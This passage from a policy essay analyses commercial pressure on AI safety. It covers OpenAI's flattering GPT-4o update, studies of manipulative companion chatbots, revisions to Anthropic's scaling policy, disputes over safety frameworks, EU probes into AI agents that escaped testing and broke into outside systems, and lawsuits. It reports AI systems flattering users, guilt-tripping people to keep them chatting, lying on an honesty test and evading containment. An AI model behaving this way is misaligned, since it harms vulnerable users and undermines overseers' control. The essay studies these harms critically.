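OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately,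 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update then did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

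*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that this version of ChatGPT stood out in trials partly because people were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure of success inside the company.

Users complained immediately. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

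OpenAI measured users' approval but not flattery, so R(t) for that risk did not exist, and the problem could arise without anyone there having to weigh revenue against harm. OpenAI's remedy, restoring the March version, also shows a weakness in using a company's previous version as the baseline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish how many crises the chatbot caused, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will miss this kind of harm.

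OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release, to block launches over personality or honesty problems even when trials look good, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. ChatGPT now suggests breaks in long sessions, and OpenAI searches for discussions of self-harm and can alert parents. Anthropic had built a test for flattery in 2022, so OpenAI was partly catching up with a rival.

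Commercial pressure returned within months. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That goal alone would not breach the constraint, since a better search function could also bring people back. But OpenAI could have weighed it against data it had on users' mental health. In a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Under a non-aggravation constraint, a manager would have had to meet the growth goal without raising that percentage.

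### Users who keep coming back

Users reward flattery even when it worsens their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that eleven leading models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel they had had with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who used the flattering model judged themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. These were stated intentions after a single conversation about a low-stakes quarrel. Still, a company that chooses between models by user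 ratings will choose the more flattering one.

Companion apps have a stronger reason to keep people chatting, since they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an audit in which a language model chatted with six popular apps and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app replied with a ploy such as a guilt trip or a hint of something interesting to come. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. The audit cannot show whether designers wrote these ploys on purpose or a model learned them in training, but a standing duty would cover both.

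Engagement in the first week is also a poor guide to what people want after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly, then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Users of those versions also felt sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use had no measurable benefit for their psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point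 scale.

Evidence of lasting harm is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily involved with the chatbots spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being, after accounting for how they felt at the start. The effects were small, and nearly two-thirds of the users had dropped out. The follow-up survey measured time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw from others and turn to the app, rather than the reverse.

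*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that points the other way. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with a companion or to play word games for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. The word games were more habit-forming. A trial this short and small could easily miss a harm that builds over a year or affects one user in a hundred. The evidence that engagement misleads companies is therefore much stronger than the evidence that companions hurt the average user. A limit on harm to the few who are vulnerable would need its own measurements.

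### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Rivalry has shaped the best-known safety framework. Anthropic has published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and the log at the end of the latest one records the changes:

| Version | Date | Changes that bear on the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Redefines the safety levels; allows six months of improvements between full assessments, up from three |
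| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders out of the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause; adds risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Adds that the company may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's trustees demand outside review of a risk report |
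| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated research; gives full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

The pause in the early versions was less absolute than many readers thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, cite a footnote in the 2023 version that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, provided Anthropic also pressed the US government to regulate.

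Some of the smaller edits loosened rules shortly before they would have applied. Anthropic removed the threat from sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month the standard first took effect. It argued that someone who wants to build a weapon is more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal the model. That is plausible, but a company could also make this argument because the standard had become expensive to meet.

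Version 3.0 made the large change. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. In Version 3.0, it argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It also argued that if one company stopped to build better safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic declined to be that careful company, which earns 60 in the payoff table. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

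The argument also assumes that Anthropic's presence among the leading companies makes the world safer on balance, and that a pause would not change how rivals behave. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of the first assumption. The second may not hold, because a leading company that gave up revenue out of fear of its own product might well alarm a few governments into acting.

A more convincing argument for the change comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so the staff who measured capability had a strong reason to find that the model fell just short. Karnofsky does not think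 that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But when a company cannot change a limit that threatens its survival, it will be under pressure to skew the measurement instead. A numerical tolerance would have the same problem unless someone outside the company did the measuring.

### What version 3.4 still requires

Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards against known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now, whatever its rivals do. Once a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic also promises, regardless of its rivals, to extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry as a whole do much more at that point, probably including security that could withstand attempted theft by some governments. Anthropic could therefore keep its promises while selling a far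 more dangerous model with safeguards no stronger than today's.

Other promises depend on competitors. They mostly concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

1. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
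2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs.
3. If it has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything. This applies to models at any level.

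These promises do not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. In that case, or when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals, it has no duty to delay. Each promise applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom have. The old policy required a company in doubt to keep its safeguards, but the new one does not require it to add any. Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

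The policy also makes it harder to quietly use a competitor as an excuse. Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also explicitly approve the report. When industry-wide risk is high, a report that relies on this reasoning must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI's clause on rivals requires a public acknowledgement but no vote by directors. Anthropic's rule is weakened by the fact that the company itself decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the first draft is written by people who would want to avoid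 the extra vote.

Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, changed their minds as they studied version 3.0. They first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They became more positive because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, its reports now cover models that only its staff use, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise that the company would break. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause. They think that whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how others respond.

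Williams and Freund reasonably prefer honesty, but they compare only three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and invoking the exception, or dropping it openly. Anthropic could also have introduced the reports and the roadmap while leaving the pause as the default. Williams and Freund worry that an exception tempts a company to argue that it adds little risk. The new policy creates the same temptation, since marginal risk remains a permitted reason to proceed, although the board now has to approve it. They also suggest improvements that would be easy to adopt, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals and a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of capability.

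The law does not hold Anthropic to the policy either. According to Gallagher, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner framework to comply with it, which has risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the gravest risks. As a result, the law can enforce only vague promises, and the detailed policy remains voluntary.

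### When a rule is about to cost something

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. The group's most serious accusation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. The Midas Project says the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI would also have broken Californian law, because SB 53 obliges a company to follow its published framework.

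OpenAI denies this. It told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the framework, that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher notes that OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. He adds that two outside commentators, one of them a former OpenAI safety researcher, did not find the wording ambiguous.

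Nobody with authority has settled the dispute. OpenAI may well have meant what it now says it meant, but it explained the rule on the day the stricter reading would have delayed a product, and its own reading depends on a condition it cannot reliably test. A similar argument arose in July over an internal OpenAI model involved in a security incident. Fortune (2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnson, who thought the model had reached the still higher Critical level on a plain reading of the framework. OpenAI did rate a model as Critical in September, but that does not settle how it should have rated the earlier one.

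The group also found that xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK, then one week later released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit was not meant for coding models. A later xAI model scored 49%. A company maximising profit under a limit would be expected to stop just below it, though one result cannot show intent. Google's case is less clear. In February 2026 it shipped an upgrade to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that the upgrade ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's safety evaluations still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. But a week after the upgrade Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher writes that this suggested Deep Think had been running on an entirely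 new model.

All of these disputes are about whether a rule applied, and in each one the company that wanted to release the product also interpreted the rule. Gallagher adds that the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is a small amount for any of these companies.

### When caution pays

Relaxing safeguards sometimes drives customers away, contrary to the assumption in the payoff table. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because users mocked it. De Freitas and colleagues found that the manipulative farewells that kept people chatting also made them more likely to say they would quit the app, speak badly of it and hold the company legally liable. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked moderately warm models best and were put off by very warm ones. A company that looked at a year's revenue instead of a week's activity would probably choose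 a less clingy product out of self-interest.

Prioritizing safety does not seem to have hurt Anthropic commercially either. It has come first in both of the main outside safety scorecards, and Gallagher reports that its annual revenue was nearing $20 billion early in 2026. This is weak evidence, because many customers probably buy Claude for its coding ability without looking into Anthropic's safety practices. GPT-5's reception suggests that safety can hurt a company commercially, since OpenAI made a safer product and then worried that it was losing users.

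Companies also copy each other's safety improvements. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on them. The documents spread most easily, and it is harder to tell how far the safeguards spread with them. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard at comparable cost helps because one company's improvement then puts pressure on another. The promise works best for inexpensive measures that outsiders can see, such as a test for flattery.

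The market is likely to guard reasonably well against harms that customers notice and dislike, but it guards poorly against harms to other people. A subscriber will notice when a chatbot overpraises a bad business plan, but not when its filter against helping with nerve agents gets weaker. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice was not a customer of the company that made the tool, so she can't take her business elsewhere. For harms to other people, the 130 in the table is probably about right.

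### Agreeing to be careful

Two companies that both expect to end up with 80 could agree to keep their safeguards. American competition law makes them nervous about doing so, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

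To win, the subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement. Courts do not infer one merely because rivals behave alike, and executives who voice similar worries in public may have reached them independently. If there was an agreement, however, good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. A court would probably be more tolerant of companies that share methods for detecting jailbreaks or warn each other about incidents, since they still compete on price and quality. An agreement to release models later is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

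Competition authorities have good reason to distrust talks between rival companies about safety, because the companies can agree on less safety as easily as on more. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case. An exemption from competition law should therefore cover agreements to add or keep safeguards, while agreements to withhold them should remain open to prosecution.

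The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with shared testing but less with a joint slowdown, because a company would want more than a regulator's reassurance before it risked a private lawsuit.

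Companies can do some of this without an agreement. Anthropic has published promises about how it will respond to what it sees competitors do, and each company that publishes such promises still decides alone. This resembles the repeated version of the payoff table, in which the prospect of a rival's response keeps both companies from weakening their safeguards. It also requires that companies can see each other's safeguards. Auditors could supply that information by publishing comparable results for every company, without the companies having to contact each other. A law that set the same limit for every seller would go further, because companies could follow it without needing an agreement among themselves.

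## Penalties, liability and enforcement actions so far

A law that limits the risk from each seller's products will keep companies within the limit only if a breach usually costs more than it earns. A breach costs a company nothing if nobody detects it, investigators can't trace it to a product, no authority orders a change, or no penalty follows.

### From a breach to a penalty

A company's own staff are the people most likely to notice if an update makes its chatbot more dangerous than the limit allows. When the EU's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, it opened a confidential whistleblower tool, a complaint form, and a channel for firms that build on another developer's model (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Otherwise the office relies heavily on what developers declare. In an open letter, campaigners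 and researchers urge the EU to check those declarations itself, for example on evaluation results (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Penalties can make breaches harder to detect by discouraging companies from reporting them. If outsiders would discover a breach 20% of the time and the fine is the same whoever reports it, a company that reports itself pays, on average, five times as much as one that stays silent. A discount for self-reporting would have to exceed 80% to make reporting cheaper, so a regulator also needs a separate, heavier penalty for concealment.

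Tracing is fairly easy for a regulator that only has to compare two versions of a product, but much harder for someone who wants compensation. A pensioner who lost her savings to a caller using a cloned voice may have a recording of the call but can't tell which company's tool cloned the voice.

An authority may also turn out to have no power to act. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT's use of personal data and its lack of age checks. A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land, a marketing news site, explains that under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024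 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary, and the court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces those rules itself, but national authorities still enforce the rules for most other AI systems.

Finally, regulators may not impose a penalty, or the company may never pay it. According to European figures cited by PPC Land, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totaling €47,000. According to the campaign group noyb, the Irish regulator had collected less than 1% of its fines against large companies by September 2025, with billions of euros under appeal. These figures understate how strong enforcement would be for a serious breach, because many GDPR cases are small complaints and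 some of the appeals will fail.

### The deterrence sum

For developers of general-purpose models, the EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, explains. Suppose that each of the four steps succeeds two times in three, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. The expected cost of a breach is then

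3% × 20% = 0.6% of turnover.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum fine of $600 million but an expected cost of $120 million. If it cares only about money, it will commit any breach worth more than the expected cost. If detection became certain and the other enforcement steps stayed the same, the chance of a fine would rise to about 30% and the expected cost to $180 million, or 0.9% of revenue.

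The threshold at which a breach becomes profitable is probably lower. Three per cent is the maximum fine, and a regulator has to justify imposing it. The cap is also based on one year's turnover, while a breach can earn money for several. A breach that lasts three years is profitable if it brings in more than 0.2% of turnover a year. Delay also helps the company, because at an interest rate of 10%, a fine paid four years after the breach costs about a third less in today's money.

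Besides being fined, a company that breaks the law may lose customers and staff, and its directors may fear a scandal more than the size of the fine would suggest.

To make a breach unprofitable, a fine has to be at least the gain divided by the chance that the company will have to pay it. If that chance is 20%, the fine has to be at least five times the gain. Taking away only the profits is therefore a weak deterrent, because the company would still keep them four times out of five.

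### A share of turnover or a sum per violation

New York's ban on certain companion features for minors carries a maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation. At that maximum, penalties would reach 3% of revenue after 12 violations for a company with $10 million in revenue and after 24,000 for one with $20 billion.

The size of the penalty depends on what a court counts as one violation. An app with 100,000 young users could owe $2.5 billion if each child whom the companion flatters is a separate violation, but $25,000 if the whole feature is a single violation. The larger company earns that much in about forty seconds. Counting per child also makes the penalty grow with the harm, which a percentage of turnover doesn't do by itself.

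California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law fully covers and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. At a 20% chance of enforcement, the expected cost for either company is $200,000 per violation, which would barely cover one of the cheaper outside audits.

A percentage treats companies of different sizes more evenly, but the EU's rule has a fixed alternative that can weigh heavily on small ones. The maximum fine is the higher of the two, which is €15 million for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €10 million in turnover therefore risks a maximum fine of one and a half times its annual sales. Fines have to be proportionate, so no sensible regulator would impose that for a minor lapse, but investors may still look at the maximum.

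### Stopping the product

The AI Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission says the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and will use these powers if discussions are not enough.

An order to suspend sales can cost a company far more than a fine. Suppose a company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, where all its products rely on one model. A two-month suspension would lose it about 4% of its annual turnover, though the company would save some running costs. Unlike a fine, which comes after people have been harmed, an order also stops the harm.

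Italy's record offers a rough comparison of orders and fines:

| Product | Order to stop | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion app | February 2023 | €5 million, announced 19 May 2025 | The company appealed; its newer age checks still had faults |
| ChatGPT | 31 March 2023; service back by 28 April | €15 million, November 2024 | A court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
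| Character.AI | None before the fine | €158,000, 3 July 2026 | The company had 120 days to report on its corrections |

The dates of the ChatGPT order come from the Garante's *Press Room*. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the order led OpenAI within weeks to publish a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and add an age check. The later fine had much less direct effect.

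Enforcement against Replika has worked less well. The Garante blocked it in February 2023, partly because it had no age checks although its maker said it excluded minors. More than two years later, the regulator's tests found that the new checks were still deficient. The Character.AI investigation began twenty months before the fine. According to an account of the decision on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, a test in April 2025 showed that someone could still register with a birth date that made them 15. Accounts of declared minors were public by default. Character.AI's fine was about a thirtieth of Replika's, so the order to fix these faults probably matters more than the money.

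All three cases concerned privacy and age checks. None of them asked whether a product had become more dangerous than before.

Regulators are reluctant to order a product withdrawn because withdrawal also hurts people who rely on it. When Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, even lawyers for the families suing it worried about the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off dependent children. Regulators' reluctance makes withdrawal a weaker deterrent, because companies are less likely to expect it.

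A non-aggravation constraint allows a milder order, restoring the baseline version. Users keep a working chatbot, and the company loses only what the update added. OpenAI voluntarily rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025, in about 24 hours. The order works if the company has preserved the old version and no new jailbreak has made that version as dangerous as the update.

### Penalties that stop useful products

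Heavy penalties can drive out products that do more good than harm. In the early 1980s, American parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine over injuries they believed it had caused. Several manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine, prices rose steeply, and health officials worried about shortages. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and this known expense threatened manufacturers less than uncertain verdicts did.

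Testing errors add to the risk for AI companies. A harmless chatbot tested for 20 separate risks can have a 64% chance of failing at least one test. An automatic fine of 3% of turnover would then cost an innocent company an average of 1.9% of turnover per round of tests, more than three times the guilty company's expected fine in the deterrence calculation. Regulators should therefore repeat a failed test and impose a fine only if the product fails again. This delays sanctions, but it lets regulators set fines high enough to deter companies.

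Large companies can usually cope better with such penalties because they can spread a fine over more customers, keep lawyers on staff and survive a bad year. A small developer might abandon a good medical tool because one lawsuit could bankrupt the company. But penalties sometimes deter small companies too little, because a firm with $2 million can't lose $50 million, however much damage it does. Compulsory insurance would help with both problems if insurers could price the risk, but they have little history to go on and would probably overcharge careful newcomers at first.

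### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office used its new powers in August 2026 to send its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while another article on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler represents developers and saw the process at first hand, and because 29 August was a Saturday. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date.

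Some requests concerned the safety and security of models, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Others went to more than thirty companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A developer that ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on models.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's security incidents, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

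Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is uncertain, because they happened during tests. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company that disagreed would have a strong reason to go to court, and a ruling against the Commission would exempt testing, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

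Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article relied on anonymous sources, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers or ordered one to withdraw a model.

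The office may lack the staff for many such cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Politics could also slow the work. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the proceedings to raise tensions with the United States.

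### Lawsuits in the United States

American cases have moved faster than European fines, but few have reached a judgment. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or suffered psychological harm. The companies disclosed no terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). A Florida court dismissed the best-known case, concerning 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

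The families got compensation without years of appeals. Other companies learned little, because they can't weigh the risk of paying a secret amount and no judge decided what a chatbot's maker owes its users. But the lawsuits seem to have changed the product. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors in October 2025, as cases mounted and before it had settled any of these. Regulators were also investigating by then, so the lawsuits weren't the only pressure on the company.

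OpenAI faces many more claims. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against it, in Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its products were harming people, especially children. They also cite the flattery in some of its models as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

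Deception claims are easier to prove because a state can compare what the company told parents with what it knew, whereas a family suing over a death has to connect the death to the chatbot's answers. But a company could avoid a deception claim by promising less, even as its product became more dangerous.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. His office had served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state argues that this is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the rights of the public at large. Bonta wants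 a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up any profits from the risky practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

That reply is unlikely to be a good defence, because if every lab has the problem, the state has reason to sue more labs. A court has also held several companies in one industry liable for the same public nuisance before. In 2017 a Californian appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes, although nobody had shown whose paint was in which house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But courts elsewhere have been less willing to apply nuisance law to manufacturers, and Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply it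 to opioid painkillers in 2021.

California also has a lot to lose by scaring AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which is modest evidence that a company's economic importance doesn't protect it from enforcement.

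The reported claims in that suit are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, and no action under SB 53 had come to light by early December 2026. The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, made a second accusation in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). It said OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. Even if the state proved this, the fine would be small for OpenAI. An attorney general with limited staff may reasonably prefer older laws that let a court order changes and take away profits.

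### Whose product caused the harm?

People who want compensation usually have to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This test fails when rival products create the same danger. If three rival models each give a criminal gang a 70% chance of carrying out an attack, all three together give it a 97.3% chance, and any two give it a 91% chance. When a victim of an attack sues one developer, that developer can argue that the other two models would have been enough in about 94% of such cases (91/97.3). A court that accepts this will find that the attack would probably have happened anyway. The other two developers can make the same argument, so the victim recovers nothing, although the gang would have had no such help without the three models.

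Judges don't always accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. A gunman who fires the fatal shot is liable even if a second gunman was waiting to kill the victim. The excuse is harder to reject when the complaint is about a missing safeguard, because the court has to ask what would have happened if Alpha's chatbot had refused. It may find that the gang would have used Beta's instead.

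The test can fail even when only one company is involved. Suppose a chatbot's previous version led to 10 injuries a month and the new version leads to 12. The update caused two of the 12, but nobody knows which, so the chance that it caused any one victim's injury is about 17%. Courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so all 12 victims lose. On this reasoning, a victim can win with statistics alone only if the company more than doubled the risk.

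One solution is to pay each victim in proportion to the share of the risk that the update added. If each injury costs $60,000, the update has added $120,000 of harm a month, and the company would pay each of the twelve victims $10,000. Its total payments then equal the harm it added. But ten of the twelve would have been hurt anyway, and the two hurt by the update receive only a sixth of their losses.

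Companies can also argue that people hurt by a chatbot caused the harm themselves. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025, his parents sued OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company blamed, among other things, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use". American juries can often divide responsibility by percentage, so misuse may reduce an award without eliminating it. A company will find it hard to call a use unforeseeable if it tests for that use.

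### What courts did about asbestos

Asbestos cases raised much the same problem. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, can appear decades after someone breathes in asbestos fibres. Many victims had been exposed to the dust by several employers, and no doctor could tell whose fibres had started the tumour. Under the but-for test, each employer could argue that another employer's fibres might have caused it.

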